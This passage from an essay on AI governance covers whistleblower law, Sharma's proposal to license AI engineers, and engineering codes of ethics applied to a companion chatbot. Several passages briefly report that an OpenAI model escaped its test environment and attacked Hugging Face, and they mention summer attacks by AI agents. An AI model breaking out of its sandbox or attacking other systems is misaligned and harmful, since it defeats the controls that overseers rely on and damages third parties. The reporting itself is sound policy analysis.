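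Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. It was referred to the health and labour committee the same day, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still debating in early December.

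A separate House bill from October would help with products like companion apps. It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

Engineers in the European Union can already go to the press in some circumstances. The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Employees may report to an authority without telling their employer first. They may go public if the authority takes no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. If the employer then dismisses them, it has to prove that it had other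 grounds. But the directive would not protect an engineer who reported a danger that no EU rule addresses.

### What dissenters need from others

An objection can matter even if nobody acts on it, because an executive who has read a warning can no longer plead ignorance. Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the AI industry, predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the news headline about the ignored warnings would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued OpenAI over harm done by its agents. Such evidence could help victims win damages, but only after they had been harmed.

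A warning can prevent harm only if it reaches someone able and willing to stop the project. At OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Times report, the company's president and its chief information security officer made many of the daily security decisions. The company also initially dismissed independent researchers who had found flaws that exposed staff messages and users' chats. Emailed warnings from two employees had not led it to stop work, but after the attack on another company it paused training of its most advanced model and cancelled the release of another, GPT-6.1 Astra.

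*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 75 percent for its "speak-up culture", citing the company's promise of an anonymous reporting channel with protection from retaliation. Because the score rests on a promise, a company could earn it even if nobody had ever used the channel. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that employees may also censor themselves because they worry about breaking confidentiality agreements or because everyone at the company gains when a model ships. It recommends that outside reviewers interview employees privately and that managers tell employees exactly what they may disclose.

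Outside authorities can also fail to act. Jeff Morris spent five years trying to get the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the financial regulator to deal with planners who were giving elderly customers harmful advice. Novakovic recounts that Morris went to the media in 2013, and a royal commission followed. By then the bank had fired him, his family had left because of the financial stress, and doctors had diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder.

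Beri and Baker therefore recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office with enough staff to investigate reports, a way to report anonymously, and advice for people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. They would also pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission awards 10 to 30 percent, and its programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. But such awards are an incentive only where the law imposes penalties, and the monitoring that worried the two OpenAI employees may not have broken any law.

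## Whether AI development is a profession

Some people who want AI engineers to stand up to their employers propose making AI development a profession, like medicine. Because medicine is a profession, a doctor can justify refusing a hospital manager's order by saying that obeying it would be malpractice, while the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring could cite only their own judgement.

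A profession usually has five features. Its members share expertise that outsiders can't easily judge. They serve a public ideal, such as health or justice, and keep some independence from the clients or employers who pay them. The profession controls who may enter and disciplines members who fall short of its standards.

AI development has only part of the first mark of a profession. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, observes that many leading universities offer AI degrees with similar courses, but very few require students to study safety or ethics. Plenty of AI engineers want to benefit the public, and some work for companies that say they want the same, but a company can rewrite its mission without asking them. They also have little independence. CEBE, an encyclopedia of business ethics, explains that a company's lawyer must uphold the law even when breaking it would suit the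 company, and that an internal auditor must likewise follow accepted accounting principles. An engineer who finds that a labelling rule is making users lonelier has no equivalent duty to invoke. Anyone a company will hire can enter the field, and a member whom ACM expels can go on doing the same job.

Some of these marks may be historical accidents, though. Michael Davis, the philosopher who traced the whistleblower's duty to complicity, instead defines a profession as a group of people in one occupation who organise voluntarily to earn their living by openly serving a moral ideal. They must serve it in a morally permissible way and go beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality demand. *Profession and Professionalism* calls this kind of definition Socratic, because a philosopher reaches it by suggesting a wording to practitioners, testing it with counterexamples and revising it until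 everyone is satisfied. The definition doesn't mention licences, and Davis denies that a profession needs higher education.

AI engineers could therefore become a profession without the state's help if enough of them publicly committed to a higher standard than the law requires, but they haven't done so yet. The 13 people who signed "A Right to Warn" asked companies to change but took on no new standard. ACM's members come closer because their code commits them to the public good, but nobody in Griffin's interviews mentioned turning to a code for help.

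Whether AI development is a profession affects what engineers owe, because professional standards, like promises, can require members to do things that ordinary morality doesn't require of anyone. Most AI engineers haven't committed to such standards, so any special duties they have must rest on something else, such as their expertise.

### What medicine has that AI lacks

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for ethical AI. Many resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are to respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) warned against taking comfort from this resemblance, because such principles help in medicine only with the support of other conditions, four of which AI development lacked.

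Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks medicine's common aim and the fiduciary duties that back it, which are legal duties to put someone else's interests first. Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing. A developer that sells a bank a system for scoring borrowers has no equivalent of a patient, because the bank is the customer and the borrower lives with the result. Mittelstadt also noted that companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. This has changed little. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published documents on how their models should treat people, but a document that a company can revise at will doesn't create a fiduciary duty.

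Mittelstadt also thought AI lacked a professional history. Many of medicine's rules came from its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses of research subjects in the United States. AI developers now have failures of their own to learn from, including the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But Nuremberg changed medicine because people turned its lesson into specific duties, and it is too early to say whether AI engineers will do the same.

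Methods for turning principles into practice have advanced more. By 2019, researchers had tried value sensitive design and similar methods mostly in universities. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) lists three frameworks that engineers can now use: IEEE 7000, which traces stakeholders' values to technical requirements; ISO/IEC 42001, a management system with audits and logged decisions; and a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper also predicts that employers will increasingly favour engineers who know these frameworks. But Mittelstadt asked for proven methods, and a prediction about hiring isn't evidence that the frameworks improve products.

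The remaining gap was accountability. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. But American courts have almost universally declined to hold software engineers to a professional standard, according to Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*. Accountability has grown since 2019, mainly for companies, through laws such as California's SB 53 and the lawsuits against chatbot makers, but individual engineers still have no licence that could be revoked.

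Mittelstadt drew two conclusions that are hard to combine. He suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police, because it is odd to license doctors but not the people who build systems to replace doctors' judgement. He also said that AI ethics had to become an ethics of businesses, since employers will always constrain what developers can do. A licensing scheme that ignored those constraints could punish developers for decisions they had little say in.

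His comparison is with medicine as an established profession. In the mid-1800s, by Sharma's account, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and trained surgeons who dropped an instrument would pick it up and carry on using it. A wave of malpractice suits helped push American doctors towards licensing and longer training. AI development could change in the same way, though the change took decades in medicine.

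### Sharma's licensing proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants the United States to require a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not need one, just as a doctor doing laboratory research isn't practising medicine. A federal board would decide which work requires a licence, which would include training a model but might not include compiling the data. The board could also create tiers of licence, much as nurse practitioners were allowed to do work once reserved for physicians.

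The board would include practising engineers and members of the public, and Sharma suggests having as many non-practising members as practising ones. Together with professional associations, it would write detailed technical and ethical standards for each area of use. Her model is the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, field-testing draft criteria and inviting public criticism. She calls existing AI standards, including ACM's code, threadbare by comparison.

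Engineers who fell below the standard could face a malpractice suit. A jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a whole industry has been careless, but a court hearing a malpractice case has to measure the defendant against what competent members of the profession customarily do, as established by expert testimony. Sharma thinks this would protect careful engineers, including those who follow a minority school of thought that responsible professionals support. But people who had never hired the engineer could also sue, and engineers couldn't disclaim liability by contract. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do. She argues that courts won't apply this standard to AI engineers until the law requires them to be licensed.

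A disciplinary tribunal would hear cases that courts can't or won't. Suppose the standards required a month-long test of a companion chatbot's effects on users, and an engineer approved a release without one. A colleague or a parent could complain to the board, even if nobody could yet prove an injury. The board would investigate and could then order training, impose a fine, restrict the engineer to other kinds of work, or suspend or revoke the licence.

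Sharma also has an answer to the problem of many hands. In 1981, walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, and later argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that whoever puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to the person who gives final approval to an AI product.

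She thinks all this would give engineers power over their employers, even though it sounds like a burden. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice. Similarly, if the profession banned publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta couldn't order its engineers to publish them. Engineers could also cite professional standards when they wanted to share safety information with people at other companies, and they could take their licence to a competitor or a new venture.

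Probably the best reason to believe her is that a compulsory licence would make engineers who refuse harmful work harder to replace, because every lawful substitute would have to meet the same standard. In the earlier example of a labelling rule that would harm 1,000 users, suppose the chance of finding an equally capable substitute falls from 90 percent to 30 percent. Refusing then prevents harm to 700 users on average, up from 100.

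This works only where the standard is clear. If respectable engineers disagree, the company can hire one who holds the more permissive view, and malpractice law would protect that engineer. Common practice can also be bad. If most makers of companion apps trained them to prolong conversations, an engineer could defend Chai's rule as normal practice unless the board had specifically forbidden it.

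### An oath, a certificate or a licence

Gosier (2026) interviewed Sharma for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* on 7 October, after the summer's attacks by AI agents. Sharma now put less emphasis on legislation, but she still wanted a self-regulating association and a way for engineers to dissent without resigning. She said this was "not a quick fix, like passing a law", and that engineers first need to be able to meet, share information and build knowledge together. This is close to Davis's view that professions start with people who organise themselves.

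Two weeks earlier, the British Computer Society, the UK's chartered body for computing, made a similar call. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in Edinburgh that AI needs qualifications, codes and oversight like those that govern doctors and lawyers. She focused mainly on assurance, the work of checking whether AI systems are safe and whether suppliers' claims about them are true. The society leads a government-backed consortium that aims to lay the foundations for an AI assurance profession.

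Four in five members who answered the society's survey wanted recognised ethics training or certification. People who join a professional body probably want this more than other engineers do. Wanting certification also doesn't mean they would accept a tribunal that could end their careers.

An oath requires less than either. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Engineers would promise, among other things, not to create tools that people can't oversee, control or reverse. An engineer who took that literally could hardly take part in publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. Suskind, a surgeon, offers the text as a starting point and attaches no licence or penalty to it. Such an oath could still matter to engineers who mean it and give them something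 to cite to a manager, but the manager would be free to ignore it.

### The software licence that hardly anyone wanted

In June 1998 the Texas engineering board recognised software engineering as a discipline in which it would issue licences, and it sought help with the exams from ACM and the IEEE Computer Society. ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing software engineers, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000 the council voted to leave its joint committee with the Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely associated with licensing.

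Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, gave the reasons. A software engineer could get a licence only by qualifying as a Professional Engineer, which meant passing tests on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. More seriously, licensing someone would mean assuring the public that they could produce consistently dependable software, and the council thought the field knew too little to promise that. ACM still wanted computing to become a profession and, like Davis, held that a profession doesn't need licensing.

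According to Communications of the ACM's *Not Now, Not Like This*, the Texas scheme also covered only consultants, not employees of companies that made safety-critical systems. Some members of ACM's advisory panel had hoped licensing would help the field mature, which is essentially Sharma's argument, but the council decided that the likely harm outweighed any good.

Four years after the Texas decision, two Rice University professors reported in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (Communications of the ACM) that it had had practically no effect. They said that no student had asked them about it and that former students at Texas software companies had barely noticed it. The professors had been sceptical from the start and relied on what their own students and graduates told them.

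The later exam figures support their impression. NCEES, the council that runs licensing exams for American engineers, first offered a software engineering exam in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, about 16 a year, and 19 registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES dropped the exam after April 2019. The exam had official backing. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies as its developers. Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, points out that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background.

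This history shows that few people will sit a difficult exam when their jobs don't depend on it. Sharma's licence would be compulsory for anyone building commercial AI, so the history doesn't show that it would fail. But it would still need an exam that can identify people who build safe systems. Designing one may be even harder for AI than it was for ordinary software, because much of a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that someone wrote.

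### Objections to a licence

ACM's worry about immature knowledge still applies. Choi (2024) notes in *AI Malpractice* that scholars who say AI builders owe the public special duties agree little on what those duties are. Choi thinks courts should apply strict liability for now, so that injured people can win without proving carelessness. Later, courts could use the malpractice standard for questions that call for professional judgement, and ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on a baseline.

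Setting standards too early is also risky. When the computing societies tried to write down software engineering's core knowledge, *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* objected that the document favoured bureaucratic methods, and that licensing would spread those methods more widely than engineers had voluntarily accepted them.

Sharma replies that the field's immaturity is a reason to professionalise. She argues that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a profession can forbid the worst practices before it agrees on the best. Her example is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19. Reviewers examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use. Some developers had made basic errors in training or testing, yet such tools were already being used on patients. Licensing might well have prevented mistakes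 like these, because competent engineers already knew how to avoid them. It would help less with deciding how attached a chatbot should let its users become, because experts have not agreed on a standard to enforce.

Licensing can also serve the people who already have licences. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. The risk may be especially high in AI, because its builders come from so many disciplines that a standard degree requirement would shut out some of the best. Sharma would balance the board with non-practising members and rely on competition law, which the Supreme Court applied to a state dental board in 2015. These safeguards seem sensible, but a board with fewer practising engineers has a weaker claim to the up-to-date expertise that was supposed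 to make it better than a regulator.

A company might avoid the licence by building its models abroad. Sharma told Gosier that American laboratories won't slow down unless competitor countries agree to do the same, since China produces comparably powerful models, and expensive professional standards would meet the same resistance. One solution is to require a licensed engineer to approve any AI product that a company sells in the United States, wherever it was built. That would cover paid services, but not model weights that anyone can download. Sharma's exemption for open-source work leaves a similar gap within the United States.

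Mittelstadt's point about employers is harder to answer, and the Rice professors made it too. They argued that civil engineers often sell their services directly to the public, whereas companies build most software. Licensing the engineer does not constrain an executive who sets the launch date. Sharma answers that the executive would need a licensed engineer's approval and couldn't get it for substandard work. Accountants have long had that kind of power, but Sharma concedes that lax accounting contributed to more than one financial crisis. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed a law tightening the rules. A licence probably strengthens an engineer's position, but it does not replace rules that apply to the company.

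Congress could also punish individuals without creating a profession. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would allow ten-year bans from the industry for individual employees. A ban would feel much like losing a licence, but a government department would set the rules, so engineers would not gain the collective voice that Sharma wants for them.

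The newest objection is that AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a licence would test people on work they no longer do. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, thinks this change in the work makes licensing more suitable. He points out that architects qualify without laying bricks, because their job is to produce plans that others can build from and to take responsibility for those plans. Engineers who direct coding agents are in a similar position. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes their work as shifting towards dividing up tasks and verifying results.

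The comparison assumes the engineer can check the work. An architect can study a drawing before stamping it, but one person supervising dozens of agents can't read everything they produce. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) observes that licensing systems have no way to specify what a licence certifies when the substance of the work didn't come from the licence holder. It suggests making licence holders strictly liable for AI output they sign, or certifying the process that produced it.

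Strict liability would make engineers careful about what they signed, but few would accept it for code they couldn't check unless their employer covered the cost. Certifying the process is more realistic, because an engineer can confirm which tests the team ran and who reviewed the results. The licence could then be narrower than Sharma's, required only of the people who approve the release of high-risk systems. Far fewer people would need to be examined, and the public would know whose approval to question when something went wrong.

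## Codes of ethics and what they change

An engineer can follow a code of ethics without a licence, an exam or an employer's permission. Three codes cover much of the work of building AI. ACM wrote its code, last revised in 2018, for everyone in computing. IEEE wrote its code for its members, and its board added a reference to "intelligent systems" in November 2017. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is more traditional and covers both bridges and software. Its first rule is that engineers shall "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

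IEEE members also promise to hold paramount the public's safety, health and welfare, and the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, written jointly with ACM, commits software engineers to the same three goals. The NSPE code also tells engineers to serve each employer as "faithful agents or trustees", and the paramount clause is most useful for settling conflicts between the two duties. If loyalty to the employer would endanger the public, the public comes first. "Paramount" can't mean that safety outweighs everything else, because that would rule out selling any product that carries some risk, such as a car. The clause also doesn't rank the public's safety against its welfare, which is a problem for a product that comforts some users and harms others.

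### The codes applied to a companion chatbot

Suppose an engineer is about to train a companion chatbot with Chai's rule, under which a reply counts as good if the user writes back. The company plans to release the chatbot to everyone, including teenagers, after a live test that measures only how long people talk.

Under the ACM code, engineers shouldn't collect personal information for one purpose and use it for another without the person's consent. A company therefore needs people's consent to turn messages they wrote to friends into training labels. A sentence buried in the terms of service probably isn't enough, because the code also calls for policies that let people understand how a company uses their data.

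The code is stricter about testing and calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently while people use it, or not deploy it. Nobody knows how a year with this chatbot would affect a shy 14-year-old. The engineer therefore shouldn't release it without a plan to keep checking how users are doing, which conversation length doesn't measure.

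ACM and IEEE also require honesty about what a system can do. The company couldn't advertise the chatbot as a remedy for loneliness based on a test that didn't measure loneliness.

ACM has published an analysis of a fictional product that, like Chai's, learns from its users. The makers of Blocker Plus, a web filter for schools and libraries, use feedback from users to train it to recognise unsuitable pages. Activists flood it with false reports, and it starts blocking pages about gay marriage, vaccination and climate change. ACM concludes that the makers should have protected the system better against misuse and must now correct it. The case is fairly easy because hardly anyone would defend what the filter did.

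The chatbot case is harder because the code can support either side. Suppose the company monitors its users, as the code requires, and finds that 90 in 100 enjoy the conversations and come to no harm, while the other ten see less of their friends. An engineer could cite the duty to avoid harm and the instruction to give priority to the less advantaged as reasons to drop the labelling rule. A colleague who wanted to keep it could cite the duty to contribute to well-being and the right to autonomy, since most users are adults who like the app. ACM accepts that its principles can conflict and describes the code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

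The codes give uneven guidance for when a manager overrules an engineer. ACM makes the engineer's ethical judgement the final guide on whether to work on an assignment. It also requires engineers to report signs of risk. If leaders don't act, engineers may need to blow the whistle, but ACM warns that misguided reports can also do harm. IEEE members must promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, but the IEEE code doesn't specify whom to tell.

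NSPE members must notify an outside authority, where appropriate, if someone overrules them in a way that endangers life or property, or if an employer insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards. They must also report violations of the code to professional bodies and, when relevant, to public authorities. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which has seven licensed engineers, has published more than 650 opinions on how the code applies to particular cases. EZ-pdh's *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, a training course, describes one of these cases, in which an engineer at a defence company reported subcontractors' excessive costs and delays without result. The board decided that he had a right to keep pressing the matter but no duty to, because public safety was not at stake. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot keeps people up late but breaks no engineering standard, its engineer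 probably has a right to keep objecting but no duty to. If the chatbot encourages suicide and a manager overrules the engineer's warning, the engineer must notify an authority. The board also considered AI in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, but that case was about an engineer who used AI to draft design documents, not one who built it.

### Who can be punished

ACM can discipline only its own members, including members of its special interest groups. It can expel them or bar them from its conferences or from publishing in its journals, though those bans would hurt an academic more than an engineer at an app company. ACM may also decline a complaint if the matter is already in a lawsuit or under government investigation. If a parent had complained about an engineer at Character.AI while Megan Garcia's case was in court, ACM could have declined to act.

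ACM has received only five to ten complaints a year under its code since the 2018 revision, according to a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM. Of those, only two to five were within scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. ACM gets far more complaints about publications, such as plagiarism. It receives about 100 of these in a typical year and can act on about 35.

The bylaws of IEEE (2022) provide for expulsion, suspension, censure and loss of membership grade. People can report members, staff, and non-members who take part in IEEE activities, such as conference speakers. But IEEE does not accept reports about other organisations, including members' employers, so nobody could use its reporting line to complain about a companion-app company. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension for breaking the clause against harassment, not for a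 harmful design.

The paramount clause has more force for engineers who hold a state licence. *Ethics Program* (2026), a training presentation for engineers in North Carolina, lists it among the rules of the state's licensing board. An engineer who breaks it risks losing the right to practise. Hardly any AI engineers have such a licence, and ACM or IEEE can only revoke a membership that AI engineers don't need for their jobs.

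A professional body can also help members who obey its code. IEEE's board once voted to support the court case of Salvador Castro, the engineer fired over the dangerous incubator. According to a campaigner's account in ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, IEEE later barred its ethics committee from giving members advice or support, and he spent two and a half years getting the board to lift the ban, which it did in November 2017. On its reporting line, IEEE still tells members who need help with an employer to find their own counsel or consult the employer.

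### Does reading a code change decisions?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM code in an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that it was based on strong ethical standards.

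Everyone then read 11 vignettes, short descriptions of situations that require a decision. The researchers had based most of them on dilemmas that programmers had posted online, about matters such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, among either students or professionals.

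One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen ACM's code of ethics would have written software to evade a test, as would 21 of the 56 who hadn't. Such software would clearly breach ACM's rules on honesty, but reading those rules a few minutes earlier didn't seem to make the professionals less likely to write it.

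The study could easily have missed a modest effect, though. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers could reliably detect an effect only if the code changed the answers of roughly a quarter of them. On the vignette about responsibility to report, 71 percent of the professionals with the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59 percent of those without it. The difference between the two student groups was about the same size. These differences may be due to chance or to a real effect of the code.

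The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding the code to a general appeal to ethics, which may be smaller than the code's effect when ethics isn't mentioned. Some people in the comparison group may also have had the code in mind, since 39 of the professionals already knew that ACM had one.

A vignette study like this randomly assigns who reads a document, so it can isolate the effect of reading it, but it can't show what people do when a launch is a week away and their bonus depends on it. It also misses another way people use a code. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* reports that one young programmer, after reading ACM's code, knew what to say if a boss repeated a certain kind of request. The programmer seems to have known already that the request was wrong, and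 needed help refusing it. This is only an anecdote, and the article plainly favours the code, but no questionnaire about private decisions would pick up such an effect.

Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect. They also cite a 1996 study by Susan Harrington, in which codes did little to deter information-systems employees from misusing computers. The employees' tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. This fits the later experiment by Román Almánzar and colleagues, in which reading about their responsibility for bias affected what programmers intended to do. That experiment gave its two groups opposite messages, which made an effect easier to find. Its participants were programmers in general, so it is not direct evidence about people who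 build AI. A code also can't affect a decision if nobody thinks of it, and none of the AI practitioners Griffin interviewed did.

The best evidence on enforcement comes from a 2010 meta-analysis of more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions in organisations. The researchers grouped the causes into "bad apples" (the people), "bad cases" (the issue they faced) and "bad barrels" (the organisation). Once they accounted for other factors, merely having a code of conduct had no detectable relationship with unethical choices, but people made fewer such choices where organisations enforced their codes.

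Much of this evidence is correlational, and a company that enforces its code probably also hires and manages people differently. Still, the result helps explain why McNamara and colleagues found so little effect, since they gave people a code that no one was going to enforce. The meta-analysis also found that several factors predicted people's behavior better than they predicted people's stated intentions, so studies of intentions can be misleading in either direction.

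In that research, employers do most of the enforcement. A manager sees an engineer's work every week and can reward it or stop it, whereas ACM investigates only a handful of complaints a year from across all of computing.

### Making developers want to build beneficial AI

Enforcement may not be enough if engineers resent the rules. In his 2017 paper on promoting beneficial AI, Baum distinguishes two ways to influence AI researchers. Extrinsic measures come from outside their community, either as constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or as incentives, which make a design more or less rewarding. Both usually require someone to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures aim to make researchers want to build beneficial AI. For example, a law against training chatbots to prolong conversations would be extrinsic, while persuading engineers that this treats lonely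 people badly would be intrinsic.

Baum's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The success of a rule depends partly on how the people it applies to react.
2. People who accept a rule follow it with little enforcement, while people who resent it may evade or defy it.
3. So anyone who makes rules for AI researchers should consider how the researchers will react.
4. It is also possible to change researchers' motives directly, by building social norms, choosing messengers they respect, framing the message well and attaching a stigma to harmful designs.
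5. Most efforts to promote beneficial AI have concentrated on extrinsic measures.
6. So intrinsic measures deserve much more attention, and are at least as important as extrinsic ones.

There was little research on AI developers, so Baum relied on examples from elsewhere. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally work, though the authorities rarely enforce them. But some people believe that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more flag burning by making it a protest against repression.

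The second example is speculative, since there has never been such an amendment. But something similar happened in 1989, when Congress passed an ordinary law against flag burning and protesters burned flags the day it took effect. A field experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, published in 2000, is better evidence that rules can backfire. Six daycare centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty about keeping the staff waiting and started treating the extra time as something they could buy.

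A company could make the same mistake by taking a fixed sum from a team's bonus for every complaint about compulsive use, because the team might conclude that compulsive use was acceptable at that price. But the Haifa fine was only about three dollars, so the experiment doesn't show that heavy penalties backfire.

Research on rewards also gives Baum some support. In 1999 the psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that people who expected a tangible reward for an interesting task were often less inclined to continue it once the rewards stopped. Praise tended to have the opposite effect. Most of these were laboratory studies of tasks such as puzzles, which are very different from a career in AI. Social norms have been tested on a much larger scale. In 2011 the economist Hunt Allcott reported that households used about 2 percent less electricity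 on average when American utilities sent them letters comparing their use with their neighbours'. The effect was small, and households also save money by using less electricity, while an engineer who rejects a profitable design gets no such reward.

This evidence supports Baum's claim that reactions to a rule can determine whether it works. It doesn't establish that intrinsic measures are at least as important as extrinsic ones. Showing that would require comparing their effects on the same people. The distinction between the two is also not entirely clear. Baum counts stigma as an intrinsic measure, but an engineer who avoids a design only because colleagues would despise it is avoiding a penalty, as they would be under an extrinsic measure.

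A bigger difficulty is that Baum's proposals concern researchers, while companies decide what to release. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven had intrinsic motivation, but the company still later dropped its promise on weapons. An engineer may sincerely want users to have fuller lives and still spend the week working towards a retention target that somebody else set.

Intrinsic measures may also work best on people who need them least. Smith School of Business' *Building a Pipeline of Ethical Leaders* describes research in which ethical leadership mainly benefited employees already disposed to be honest. But in the experiment by Román Almánzar and colleagues, the message about responsibility mattered most for programmers opposed to equality between groups. A leader's example may reach different people from an explicit statement of what the job includes, so a company has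 reason to use both.

### Training, enforcement and the employer

Training probably has to involve more than reading a code. After the vignettes, McNamara and colleagues let participants mention any news stories they recognised, and 19 of the 63 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 said they would write the software to evade a test, while 12 of the other 44 said they would. Students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics. But a story about what happened to a company and its engineers may well be easier to remember than a principle about honesty.

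ACM recommends something similar for teaching. Students given a routine exercise, such as programming a queue, might first decide that the queue will control how passengers leave an aeroplane in an emergency. They then read the code of ethics, list the principles that apply and write down their concerns about using the program that way. A companion-app company could adapt this to its own product by having engineers read a week of conversations, with users' permission, before they choose a labelling rule. The result of the 2018 experiment is a good reason to test such exercises before relying on them.

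To enforce a code of ethics, an employer would have to turn its general principles into rules that someone can check. "Avoid harm" is too vague to hold up a launch, but a safety team could block a release that breaks a rule such as "No release without a month of data on users' well-being." Under the ACM code, leaders should adopt policies that reflect its principles, reward people who follow them and act when someone doesn't. If Baum is right, engineers will comply more willingly when they understand what the data are for, and will otherwise treat the rule as a form to fill in.

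The Volkswagen case shows why training and rules also need support from the employer. McNamara and colleagues note that some of the company's software engineers objected to management about the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. By 2017 the scandal had cost the company $30 billion, and researchers estimated that the excess pollution had caused 59 early deaths in the United States. The engineers who objected already knew something was wrong, so a better-written code of ethics would have added little. They needed managers who would act on their objections, or protection if they reported the problem outside the company.

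ACM advises companies to encourage employees to raise ethical concerns by rewarding those who do. IEEE members promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation, but a manager who retaliates may not be a member. An engineer whose company has adopted the rule about well-being data can cite it when a manager wants to launch early. If the company has adopted no rule or code, the engineer can still cite the ACM code, but the manager can reply that the company never agreed to it.

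## Why voluntary agreements hold or fail

Once a company has publicly promised to follow a rule, its managers can't say the company never agreed to it. Suppose two companion-app companies pledge to test each new chatbot on users for a month before release. If both break the pledge, scandals drive some users away from all such apps. If only one breaks it, that company releases first and takes the other's customers. The table gives invented annual profits for one of the companies, in millions of dollars.

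| | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the pledge | 8 | 3 |
| Company breaks the pledge | 10 | 5 |

Breaking the pledge raises the company's profit by 2 whatever the rival does, from 8 to 10 if the rival keeps it and from 3 to 5 if the rival breaks it. The rival faces the same choice, so both break the pledge and earn 5 each, although they could have earned 8 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The managers may sincerely want the month of testing, but if only their company does it, the company earns 3 instead of 5.

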